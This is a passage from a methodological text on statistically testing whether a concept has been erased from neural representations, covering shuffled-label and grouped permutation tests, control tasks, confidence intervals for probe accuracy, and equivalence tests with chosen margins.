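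Shuffled labels do not reproduce this effect. In 768 dimensions, practically no labelling other than the real one gives both classes identical means in the edited vectors, so the shuffled runs score about 50% while the real run scores 31%. One reader described the same pattern in a comment on Etzel's post, with about 30% on real neural recordings and 50% after shuffling. Etzel replied that something must be wrong with the analysis, such as mislabelled data or unbalanced splits, and elsewhere in the comments treats scores below 45% as a warning when chance is 50%. Such low scores are a warning after erasure too. A one-sided permutation test would give p close to 1 here, which could be mistaken for unusually strong evidence of absence. An eraser that leaves a real nonlinear signal is more dangerous, because the signal raises the score while the reversal lowers it, and the probe might end up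 near 50%, as if the concept were gone.

Testing on examples that weren't used to fit the eraser removes the reversal, but a second problem remains if the probe is trained on the examples that were. Their class means are exactly equal after erasure, so a linear probe trained with a convex loss learns only a constant guess. In the previous section's example, an eraser fitted on 7,200 examples left the population means 0.65 standard deviations apart, enough for the best linear rule to reach 63% accuracy. A linear probe trained on those 7,200 examples would score 50%, while the nearest-mean probe trained on 7,200 new ones would reach about 59%. The permutation test cannot detect this problem, because it uses the same 7,200 edited vectors and the constant guess scores about the same as the shuffled runs.

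Refitting the eraser in every shuffled run would make the comparison fairer, because the shuffled scores would show the same reversal as the real one. But the null hypothesis would then be that the original vectors contained nothing about the concept before any editing. Researchers already assume this is false, or they would have no reason to erase anything, so the test loses its exact guarantee.

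The clean solution is to fit the eraser on a separate set of examples. The eraser is then a fixed function, so the remaining examples, once edited and labelled, are independent draws and the exchangeability argument applies in full. This leaves less data for fitting the eraser. If the researcher in the example above fitted it on 3,600 examples instead of 7,200, the leftover difference in population means would grow from 0.65 to 0.92 standard deviations, and the best linear rule would be right 68% of the time. Even so, a weaker eraser with a valid test seems better than a stronger eraser whose leakage the test can't detect.

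### Shuffling by author or document

Exchangeability also fails when examples come in groups. Suppose that 2,400 test tweets come from 24 authors who wrote 100 each, and the concept is the author's gender. All tweets by one author have the same label, and they probably resemble each other. If a probe tends to classify all of an author's tweets the same way, its score depends on 24 guesses rather than 2,400. A probe on a clean representation could easily get 14 of the 24 authors right, or 58%, since coin flips do at least that well about 27% of the time. Shuffling the labels tweet by tweet ignores the grouping and produces scores with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, so the 58% would look like overwhelming evidence of leakage.

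The solution is to shuffle labels between authors, so that all of an author's tweets still share a label. For representations of individual words, labels would usually be shuffled between documents instead. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, found that subgroups within classes inflate accuracy even when the classes have the same distribution, and that shuffling in blocks restores the intended false alarm rate.

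Shuffled-label scores also depend on whether the same author appears in both the training and test sets. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) tested this on data that participants in a Parkinson's disease study contributed over time. They shuffled the diagnoses between participants and retrained the classifier after each shuffle. When a participant's records were in both sets, the classifier could score above chance on the shuffled diagnoses by identifying the participant and using the diagnosis paired with them in training. When each participant's records were in only one set, the shuffled scores centred on chance.

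After erasure, a probe might score 70% on real gender labels and also about 70% on labels shuffled between authors. The p-value would be large, and the vectors might contain nothing about gender in general. But they would still identify the authors, so anyone with labelled tweets from the same people could recover their genders. If the erasure is supposed to protect those people, a large p-value from this design does not show that it has.

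Grouped shuffling can only produce a small p-value if there are enough groups. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) point to biomedical studies that report almost perfect accuracy on thousands of images or more, taken from only tens of independent specimens. They shuffle labels between specimens and note that the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of distinct relabellings. If a dataset has three authors of each gender, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two genders throughout normally leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the smallest p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, and the test cannot reject at 0.05 however much text those six people wrote.

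### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also train probes on random labels, but to find out whether a probe that predicts, say, parts of speech is reading them from the representation or has learned the task itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A flexible probe can do well on this task by memorising each word's label, because many words in the test set also occur in training. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the probe's accuracy reflects the representation more than the probe's ability to memorise.

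In a permutation test on independent examples, the probe can't memorise anything that would help on the test set, so the shuffled scores stay near chance. Shuffling labels between authors who appear in both the training and test sets, as in the tweet example, is much closer to a control task, with authors in place of words.

Selectivity is a poor measure of leakage. A probe with 60% accuracy on gender and 60% on a control task has zero selectivity, but an adversary using it would still guess gender correctly 60% of the time. Subtracting the control score makes sense when the question is whether a model encodes a linguistic property, and it discourages researchers from using very flexible probes. Someone checking an erasure should use the most powerful probe available, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend. Control tasks can still help check that the probe is working. If it cannot learn even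 arbitrary labels for frequent words from the edited vectors, its failure to predict the concept is weak evidence that the concept was erased.

### The running example

For the running example, a calculation can replace the shuffled runs. If the vectors contain nothing about the concept and the test examples are independent, the number of correct answers is distributed like the number of heads in 2,400 coin flips, with a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of about 24.5. The probe's 1,224 correct answers are 0.98 standard deviations above the mean, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.16. A full permutation test should give nearly the same p-value, provided the researcher trained a single probe and fitted the eraser on other data.

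Most researchers would call this result "not significant", but it doesn't show that the concept is gone. A probe with a true accuracy of 52% would also get 1,224 or fewer right about 16% of the time, so the data fit two percentage points of leakage as well as they fit none. How often a test of this size would miss a given amount of leakage depends on its power (see "How much data a claim of absence requires"). The p-value also doesn't address the training and family gaps.

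If the researcher fitted the eraser on the training and test examples together, a score of 51.0% could even be a bad sign. In that case, a simple linear probe should score about 31% on vectors with no signal left, so something in the vectors may have raised the score by 20 points.

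## Confidence intervals for the accuracy of a probe

The running example's 1,224 correct answers out of 2,400 gave a p-value of 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's true accuracy runs from 49.0% to 53.0%, so at that level of confidence this probe is at most three percentage points better than chance.

### Why the upper end matters

Here are three possible results for two balanced classes:

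| Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50.0% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 1,224 of 2,400 | 51.0% | 49.0% to 53.0% |
| 122,400 of 240,000 | 51.0% | 50.8% to 51.2% |

The first result has the best point estimate and would easily pass a shuffled-label test, but its confidence interval includes leakage of almost ten points. The third result would fail any such test, because 51.0% on 240,000 examples is nearly ten standard errors above chance, but its interval excludes leakage above 1.2 points. If the vectors' intended use can tolerate two points of leakage, only the third result is evidence that the leakage is small enough.

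The lower end of the interval can matter too, because an adversary can reverse the answers of a probe that is right 40% of the time and be right 60% of the time. In the running example, the lower end is only one point below chance, so the upper end sets the limit on the adversary's accuracy.

### Computing the interval

For an observed accuracy â on n test examples, the textbook 95% interval is â plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(â(1−â)/n). It relies on a normal approximation that works badly near 0% and 100%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example where the true rate is 0.5%. The interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

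The Wilson interval avoids most of this trouble. It contains every accuracy p that a test would not reject, using the standard error that would apply if p were the true accuracy:

$$|\hat a - p| \;\le\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.645 for a 90% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p. With k correct answers out of n, its two solutions are

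$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat a(1-\hat a)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

For the running example, this gives 49.0% to 53.0% at 95% confidence and 49.3% to 52.7% at 90%. (Equivalence tests, the subject of the next section, use the 90% interval.)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its ends, L and U, are the solutions of

$$P(X \ge k \mid a = L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid a = U) = 0.025,$$

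where X is the number of correct answers out of n and a is the true accuracy. If the true accuracy were U, a score as low as 1,224 would occur only 2.5% of the time. This method gives 48.98% to 53.02%, against 49.00% to 53.00% for Wilson.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for every n and every true accuracy, but often more, which makes it wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it wastefully conservative and recommend Wilson, among others, for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, also prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval. Clopper-Pearson still seems the better choice here, because the harmful mistake in a claim of absence is an upper end that is too low, and with 2,400 test examples the exact guarantee raises the upper end by only 0.02 percentage points.

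With thousands of examples and an accuracy near 50%, even the textbook interval is fine. The choice of interval matters when the researcher scores a rare class separately. If the test set has 50 examples of that class and the probe identifies none of them, the textbook standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 0%. Bowyer and colleagues warn that this happens for any model that gets everything right or everything wrong. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

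### The difference from the majority guess

Leakage is a difference between two accuracies, so its standard error depends on how often the probe and the majority guess disagree. Suppose the test set is stratified, meaning that the researcher fixed the number of examples from each class in advance. The majority guess then scores exactly c, with no sampling error. When the probe departs from that guess, it gains a correct answer if the example belongs to the minority class and loses one if it belongs to the majority class. With D<sub>min</sub> departures among the n<sub>min</sub> minority examples and D<sub>maj</sub> among the n<sub>maj</sub> majority examples,

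$$\hat a - c = \frac{D_{min} - D_{maj}}{n}.$$

If the probe departs with probability r whatever the label, the two counts are independent binomials with variances r(1−r)n<sub>min</sub> and r(1−r)n<sub>maj</sub>. These add up to r(1−r)n, and dividing by n² gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

With 2,400 test examples, the standard error is 1.02 points if the probe departs half the time, 0.40 points if it departs 4% of the time, and zero if it never departs. Without stratification, the paired formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies instead. It gives the standard error of the average per-example difference between the two classifiers' scores. For balanced classes this is √(r/n), or 1.44 points at r = 50%, compared with 1.02 points when the class sizes are fixed.

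A small standard error can mean that the probe rarely departed from a constant prediction. A probe that departs on 4% of examples can't score more than four points above chance, even if every departure is correct. Suppose it departs on 96 of the 2,400 balanced examples and is right on 54 of them. The leakage is 0.5 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 1.3, which looks better than the running example. But the same probe might have shown much more leakage with a different training procedure.

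The extreme case is a probe that always outputs the majority class. It scores exactly at chance on any vectors, with a standard error of zero. The interval is correct because a constant guess has zero true leakage, but this is known without collecting any data.

A probe's scores may still track the concept even when it gives the same answer for every input. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found something similar when asking language models whether their internal computation had been altered. One model gave the same answer every time, so its answers could not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones and had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.) The model's stated confidence, however, distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.647. A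 researcher checking an erasure should therefore report both how often the probe departs from the majority guess and the AUROC of its predicted probabilities.

Accuracy can also miss leakage when the classes are unbalanced. A probe that departs at random loses accuracy, because most of its departures are wrong. Its expected leakage is −r(2c − 1), which is −6 points if chance is 56%, as for gender in the biographies data, and the probe departs half the time. Suppose a stratified test set has 1,344 majority and 1,056 minority examples, and the probe departs on 600 of each. Its accuracy is exactly 56%, so the reported leakage is zero and the concept would count as erased under the half-point rule of Avitan and colleagues. But the probe departs on 57% of minority examples and only 45% of majority examples. This gap is about six standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence that the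 vectors contain information about gender. For unbalanced concepts, an interval for the difference between the two departure rates is therefore much more informative than one for the accuracy.

### Sources of variation in a probe's score

All the intervals so far treat the probe and the eraser as fixed and cover only the luck of the test sample. A repeat of the whole experiment would also draw different training examples, start the probe from different random weights and fit a new eraser. If a(f) is the true accuracy of a probe trained in one such repeat, the variance of the observed accuracy is

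$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{a(f)\,(1-a(f))}{n}\right] + \mathrm{Var}\big(a(f)\big).$$

The formulas above estimate only the variance from sampling the test examples. If the true accuracy also varies between repeats with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the total standard deviation for 2,400 test examples is 1.43 points instead of 1.02.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several of these sources in five tasks by rerunning training 200 times while varying one source and holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and tuning the training settings caused about as much as changing the initial weights. In the classification tasks, the simple binomial formula roughly matched the spread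 from resampling the data. But *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties* (2022) found that the formula consistently underestimated the spread across 20 data splits, so the second term may not be small.

Different ways of repeating the experiment cover different sources:

| What the researcher repeats | Test sample | Training sample | Probe initialisation | Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
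| Nothing (formula), or resampling of test examples only | yes | no | no | no |
| Probe training with new random seeds | no | no | yes | no |
| Probe training on resampled examples, with new seeds, scored on the same test set | no | yes | yes | no |
| The same, scored on a resampled test set | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same, with the eraser refitted on its own resampled examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |

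Resampling here usually means the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement. The researcher should split the data into eraser, probe and test portions first and then resample within each portion. Otherwise copies of one example can land in several portions, which causes the same problems as fitting the eraser on test data.

A bootstrap training set of 7,200 examples contains only about 4,550 distinct ones. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2013) notes that duplicates seem to teach a classifier less than new examples do, so bootstrap estimates of performance tend to be too low. Underestimating a probe's accuracy makes the eraser look more effective than it is. It is safer to use the bootstrap for the spread of the scores and to take the accuracy from a probe trained on all 7,200 examples.

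Many papers vary only the random seed when they compute intervals. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), a small image recognition study, the intervals come from four training runs and the test set has 31 photographs. The paper warns that its intervals omit the uncertainty from the test photographs and from the choice of split. If training is very stable, all four runs could have the same accuracy, which would give an interval of zero width even though 31 photographs are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) handles this well by stating which kind of variation each interval represents. It uses variation between seeds for synthetic tasks, where 50,000 test points make sampling error tiny, and sampling error for real datasets. Published erasure results often have no interval, as a later section describes.

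#### Spread between seeds can itself be evidence

If the vectors contain no information about a balanced concept, every fixed classifier has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. The second variance term is then zero, and the scores of different seeds differ only through sampling error. A spread wider than sampling error would produce is evidence that information remains, even if the average accuracy is at chance.

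*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that untrained image classifiers with ten possible classes averaged chance accuracy, 10%, but individual random initialisations scored anywhere from 6% to 14%. Sampling error on the dataset's 10,000 test images is only about 0.3 points. The scores vary more than this because images of the same class look alike, so a random function tends to give them similar outputs, which may match or miss the right label by accident. The images contain their class, yet the average over seeds is what one would expect if they did not. An erasure study that reports an average of 50% over ten seeds should therefore also show the ten scores.

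An adversary would keep the best of the ten probes, one per seed, rather than settle for average accuracy. To bound the true accuracy of all ten at once, the researcher can divide the 5% error allowance by ten. With a test set of 2,400 examples, this widens each interval from about ±2.0 to ±2.9 points.

#### Which variation belongs in the interval

The claim determines which steps of the experiment to repeat. An interval for one released eraser should keep that eraser fixed, because refitting would mix in the leakage of erasers that nobody will use. A claim that a method works in general requires refitting the eraser. For a closed-form method like LEACE, the fitted eraser depends only on the data. The method of Avitan and colleagues trains a nonlinear probe from scratch every eight rounds and uses it to steer the edits, so the random seed can change the eraser even when the data stay the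 same.

### Examples that come in groups

The formulas also assume that the test examples are independent. Words from the same document usually aren't, for the same reason as tweets by the same author. Let ρ be the correlation between the probe's success on two examples from the same document, and m the number of examples per document. Each example's variance then comes with m − 1 covariances, each ρ times as large, so the effective sample size is

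$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the 2,400 test examples are words from 240 documents, ten from each, and ρ is 0.2. The denominator is 2.8, so the test set is equivalent to about 860 independent examples. The running example's 95% interval widens to 47.7–54.3%, and the largest leakage consistent with the data grows from 3.0 to 4.3 points.

Larger groups reduce the effective sample size more. The previous section's 2,400 tweets came from 24 authors. If ρ is again 0.2, the tweets are equivalent to only about 115 independent examples, and collecting more tweets from the same authors could not raise this number above 24/0.2 = 120.

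In practice, a researcher doesn't need to know ρ. Miller's clustered standard error estimates the correlation from the data, by adding up the products of the deviations from the average score for every pair of examples in the same group:

$$SE_{clustered}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i \ne j \in g}(s_i - \hat a)(s_j - \hat a)$$

Here s<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer to example i is correct and 0 otherwise, and g runs over the groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, while the usual formula gave 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two were close (0.51 and 0.46). *evalci* (2026), a Python library for language model evaluations, calculates clustered and paired intervals from item-level scores. One can also bootstrap whole documents instead of words.

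The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that both clustered and ordinary intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should. They suggest a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. With only 24 authors, a researcher should probably use a model like this.

No formula can correct for a split that puts parts of one group in both the training and test sets. Beleites and colleagues classified about 2,550 light-scattering measurements of single cells into five types. When they treated each measurement as independent, their classifier recognised 91% of one type of breast cancer cell, and 90% of their repeated cross-validation runs gave between 90% and 92%. When they kept each batch of cells entirely in either the training set or the test set, it recognised 31%. The narrow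 range reflected only how stable the first procedure was, and that procedure did not measure accuracy on new batches.

### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval for a fixed probe's accuracy accounts only for sampling error, so its upper end does not limit the accuracy of the best possible classifier.

Resampling the training data shows how much a probe's accuracy varies, but not how far the probe falls short of the best one in its family. If Dubois and colleagues repeated their experiment on three examples per class, using different examples each time, the accuracies would scatter around 37%, and an interval built from them would exclude the 76% that the same kind of probe reached with the full training set.

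The interval also does not account for the family gap. Suppose the concept is the sign of a product of ten coordinates, as in the earlier example, and a trained network stays at chance. With a million test examples, the interval would be about 49.9% to 50.1%, even though the vectors determine the concept completely. Past a certain point, extra labelled data is more useful for training than for testing. In the running example, doubling the test set would lower the upper end only from 53.0% to 52.4% if the observed accuracy stayed the same, while adding the same 2,400 examples to the probe's training set would enlarge it by a third.

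## Equivalence tests: showing that accuracy lies close to chance

The 90% confidence interval for the probe's accuracy in the running example is 49.3% to 52.7%. Whether that is close enough to chance depends on how much leakage the researcher can accept. In an equivalence test, this amount is called the margin, and the null hypothesis is that the true accuracy differs from chance by at least the margin. Rejecting the null hypothesis supports the claim that any leakage is smaller than the margin. With this test, having little data makes it harder to claim that the information is absent.

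### Why ordinary significance tests do not fit

An ordinary test takes chance accuracy as the null hypothesis, so a small sample helps a researcher who hopes to report that a concept is absent. With 100 test examples, a probe whose true accuracy is 55% fails to reach significance about three times in four. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in a project that repeated published experiments in cancer biology. The project treated 15 of the original effects as null results, and one of its criteria counted a replication as a success if neither study was significant. Eleven of the 15 passed. In one of them, both studies had estimated large effects but had too few samples to reach significance. Pawel and colleagues point out that researchers can nearly always meet this criterion by making the replication small. With an equivalence test and a generous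 margin, only four of the 15 passed, and the rest were inconclusive.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem by making harmless differences significant. *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* (Franz and von Luxburg, 2014) re-analysed a study in which participants watched videos of two interrogations, one with a lying suspect, and picked out the liar 49.6% of the time. The experimenters then flashed a suspect's photograph too briefly for participants to consciously see it and had them sort words such as "honest" and "deceitful". Participants were 4.4 milliseconds faster on average when the word matched the suspect, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The original study concluded that people can detect lies accurately without being aware of it.

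If that were true, a participant's response time should reveal whether the word and the suspect matched. Franz and von Luxburg tried to classify single trials this way. Splitting each participant's response times at the median gave 50.6% accuracy, and a threshold trained on half the trials gave 49.3% on the other half. Even choosing the threshold that best fitted each participant's own data, which overstates accuracy, gave an average of only 53.7%. They conclude that no classifier could exceed 54% on these data, although their calculation covers only rules that compare the response time with a single threshold.

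The two analyses disagree because they depend on different kinds of spread. Individual response times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds, which more data would not reduce. The standard error of the average difference was only about 2 milliseconds, because 66 participants each completed about 180 trials per condition, and more trials would reduce it further. The average difference was 0.03 standard deviations of individual response times, and the best threshold for separating two bell curves that far apart is right 50.6% of the time.

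This reassurance does not carry over directly to erasure, because a trial has one response time but a representation has hundreds of coordinates. If the classes differed by 0.03 standard deviations in each of 768 independent coordinates, the best linear rule would be right about 66% of the time. Because small shifts can add up to a serious leak, the margin should apply to the accuracy of a probe that uses the whole vector.

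### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a new version of a drug works like the old one. *Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018), which adapts it to checking passenger counters, traces the standard procedure to papers by Westlake in 1981 and Schuirmann in 1987. Many recent machine learning papers cite Schuirmann together with a primer that Lakens wrote for psychologists in 2017.

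The procedure is known as two one-sided tests, or TOST. Let c be chance, δ the margin and a the probe's true accuracy. There are two null hypotheses:

$$H_0^-:\ a \le c-\delta, \qquad\qquad H_0^+:\ a \ge c+\delta$$

The researcher computes one statistic for each, using the standard error that would apply if the true accuracy were exactly at that limit:

$$z^- = \frac{\hat a-(c-\delta)}{SE^-}, \qquad z^+ = \frac{\hat a-(c+\delta)}{SE^+}, \qquad SE^\pm=\sqrt{\frac{(c\pm\delta)(1-c\mp\delta)}{n}}$$

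The researcher rejects the first hypothesis at the 5% level if z<sup>−</sup> is above 1.645, and the second if z<sup>+</sup> is below −1.645. The researcher may claim equivalence only after rejecting both, and the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

In the running example, with a margin of three percentage points, z<sup>−</sup> is 3.93 and z<sup>+</sup> is −1.96. The p-values are 0.00004 and 0.025, so the probe passes. With a margin of two points, z<sup>+</sup> is −0.98 and its p-value is 0.16, so the probe fails.

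*Multiple testing* (2026) explains why TOST does not need a correction, although running two tests usually requires one. The true accuracy cannot be both too low and too high, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%. For the same reason, the matching confidence interval is the 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% Wilson interval lies entirely between c − δ and c + δ.

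Here are five possible results with balanced classes and a margin of three points:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | 90% interval | Differs significantly from 50%? | Equivalent within ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50.0% | 41.9% to 58.1% | no | no |
| 1,224 of 2,400 | 51.0% | 49.3% to 52.7% | no | yes |
| 122,400 of 240,000 | 51.0% | 50.8% to 51.2% | yes | yes |
| 1,260 of 2,400 | 52.5% | 50.8% to 54.2% | yes | no |
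| 1,320 of 2,400 | 55.0% | 53.3% to 56.7% | yes | no |

Only the last result shows that the leakage exceeds the margin.

A failed equivalence test is not evidence of leakage. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, tested whether a commercial detector of AI-generated speech is equally accurate whatever the speaker says and whoever the speaker is. They used a margin of two points and 99% intervals, which are stricter than the usual 90%. They also randomly split recordings of the same type into halves of 1,280, so that any difference between the halves was due to chance. Two of the four random splits failed the equivalence test, with intervals of −2.7 to 0.8 and −0.8 to 2.6 points.

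Accuracy can also pass an equivalence test when it really does differ from chance, as in the table's third row. In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether software bugs that they had inserted automatically look like bugs from real project histories. When shown one code change at a time, two language models identified its source correctly 51.7% and 52.1% of the time. Both 90% intervals lie above 50%, so the models did slightly better than chance, but both lie well inside the margin of 45% to 55%.

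Some tests called equivalence tests instead take closeness as the null hypothesis. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, uses the name for a test of whether a circuit, a small part of a language model, performs about as well as the whole model. Its null hypothesis is that a certain probability lies within ε of one half. Failing to reject this hypothesis is not evidence of closeness, and a test on a small enough sample will nearly always fail to reject it, so it helps to check which hypothesis is the null.

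### The lower limit

Some applications need only one of the two tests. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on a new user's data has dropped by more than a set margin, and returns "suitable" or "inconclusive". Higher accuracy is not a problem for the user, so a one-sided test is enough.

For erasure, the probe's accuracy should be tested against both c − δ and c + δ, because an adversary can reverse the answers of a probe that is reliably wrong. After an in-sample erasure of pure noise, the nearest-mean probe from the section on shuffled labels would score about 31%. It would pass the upper test with an extremely small p-value but fail the lower one, which in this case would reveal a mistake in the experiment.

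For unbalanced concepts, even a two-sided test on accuracy can miss leakage. The previous section's probe, which scored exactly at chance (56%), would pass with a margin of two points, because the 90% interval for its leakage is about ±1.7 points. The margin should instead apply to the difference between the probe's two departure rates, which was 12 points.

### Grouped data make absence too easy to claim

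Treating related examples as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. An ordinary test then produces false alarms, while an equivalence test produces false claims of absence because the interval fits inside the margin too easily.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much dependence between answers can widen a confidence interval. Nadaf removes a small set of directions from a language model's representations during training, much as an eraser would, and measures how often the model then gives harmful answers. Without the removal, the rate was 27.7% over 2,100 answers. Because answers to the same prompt resemble each other, Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of analysis and reports a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If all 2,100 answers were independent, the interval would be about 25.8% to 29.6%. A researcher who used this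 narrower interval could claim equivalence within three points of a reference value when the data rule out only much larger differences.

Qi and colleagues handle dependence between judgments well. Each of their judges saw every pair of code changes twice, with the order swapped, and some pairs came from the same original bug. They computed their intervals by resampling whole groups of related judgments 10,000 times.

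### Choosing and defending a margin

The result depends so heavily on the margin that researchers should fix it before seeing the data. Pawel and colleagues had to set theirs afterwards, because the original studies had none. They used 0.74 standard deviations, which a textbook classes as liberal, and repeated the analysis with other values. To match the 11 successes from the non-significance rule, they needed a margin above two standard deviations. Even when two bell curves are only 0.74 standard deviations apart, samples can be assigned to the right curve 64% of the time, and few people would accept that accuracy after erasure.

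A good margin reflects the harm that a leak of that size could do, which depends on more than accuracy. If chance is 50%, an accuracy of 53% could mean that a probe has a very slight advantage on every example. It could also mean that the probe identifies the concept with certainty in 6% of examples and guesses on the rest (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53), in which case the erasure has failed completely for the people in that 6%.

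The harm also depends on how many representations of the same person an adversary can see. Suppose a probe is right 53% of the time about each of a person's posts, with independent errors. A majority vote over 101 posts would be right about 73% of the time, and over 1,001 posts about 97%. Errors on one person's posts are usually correlated, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Even so, a margin that is reasonable for a single job application may be far too wide for a social media archive.

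#### Margins from other fields

Müller and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that sells the detector, defend their two-point margin by comparing it with those of three clinical trials, which were 3.5, 8 and 12 points. This is weak support, because the trials' margins reflect the consequences of infections and blood clots. Two points is also more than the detector's entire error rate of 1.7%. Its accuracy was 98.7% for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for those from the west, with a 99% interval of 0.3 to 1.7 points for the difference. That interval lies within the margin, so the detector passes the test, even though it makes almost 80% more errors on western speakers. The paper describes accuracy as "indifferent to" the speaker's region.

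They also conclude that the detector can monitor calls without processing what people say, but equal accuracy across groups doesn't establish this. A detector's internal representations could contain the topic of every call without affecting its accuracy, and only a test on those representations would reveal it.

#### Margins from controls

Another way to choose the margin is to measure the effects an experiment produces when the true effect is known. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), a paper on control policies, ran controls in which the effect had to be exactly zero. Allowing for sampling error, these produced effects of up to 1.44%. The weakest effect the paper treated as real was 5.93%, so its margin of 2% lies above the noise and well below any effect of interest. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared nonlinear and linear probes on ten models and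 set its margin at twice a tolerance measured in its own data.

A margin based only on noise reflects how small an effect the experiment can detect, but doesn't establish that effects within the margin are harmless. For erasure, a researcher could run the whole procedure on vectors with no concept signal and on vectors with a planted signal of the smallest size that matters, then set the margin between the two results.

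*Making two action heads agree* also divides each effect by the largest effect the system could have shown. Otherwise a system that had stopped responding to anything would pass every equivalence test. Similarly, a probe that always gives the same answer scores exactly at chance on a balanced test set, so with 2,400 examples it passes with a two-point margin whatever the vectors contain. Dividing the remaining leakage by the leakage that the same type of probe found before erasure gives some protection. One remaining point is a quarter of the original leakage if that was four points, but only about 2% if it was 45.

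#### Margins that fail to support the claim

Some papers use margins too wide to support their claims. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should delegate tasks to tools, reports that two conditions are equivalent within five points, but elsewhere counts a five-point difference as a sign of a real effect. The paper acknowledges that its equivalence result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size. The test also used only three runs.

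*The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of ten points for success rates and reports that its archived materials contain no external rationale for the choice. The two estimated differences were −10.0 and −9.6 points, with p-values of 0.500 and 0.471. An estimate that falls exactly on the margin should give a p-value of 0.5.

Equivalence margins are rare in research on unlearning, a field closely related to erasure that tries to make a model lose something it has learned. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) says that this literature typically asserts similarity "by inspection" and appears not to have used equivalence tests. The paper uses a margin of five points, but notes that one of its measures varied so much between classes that the comparison would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten.

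### Reporting the tightest margin

A researcher can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support, which is the distance from chance to the further end of the 90% interval. In the running example, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the probe's true accuracy is within 2.7 points of chance. Readers can then compare this margin with the leakage they consider acceptable.

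Ferrara used this method in the introspection study from the previous section. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The 95% interval for the pooled effect excluded zero, so an ordinary test would have found a significant effect. In equivalence tests, the advantage over chance was significantly below 0.15 percentage points (p < 0.0001) and 0.11 points (p < 0.05), but not significantly below 0.10 points (p = 0.081).

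Such a tight bound can still mislead, because it covers only sampling error. Ferrara dropped pairs in which a model's answer was unreadable. Counting those answers as "no change noticed" would have reversed the sign of the main estimate and moved it by 32 times its own size, far more than the uncertainty in the bound.

The bound also applies only to the models' reports. Ferrara trained linear probes on the internal activations of two of the same models, and the probes detected the alteration 95.8% and 75.0% of the time on held-out data. The activations therefore contained the information, even though the equivalence test on the models' reports gave a result very close to chance. An equivalence test for an erased representation likewise bounds only the accuracy of the method it evaluates, and another method might still recover the concept.

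The tightest margin also helps judge informal rules, such as the half-point rule of Avitan and colleagues. With 2,400 test examples and balanced classes, even a probe that scores exactly 50.0% supports a margin no tighter than 1.7 points, so no result from a test set of that size could show that the true accuracy is within half a point of chance. The next section covers how much data that would take.

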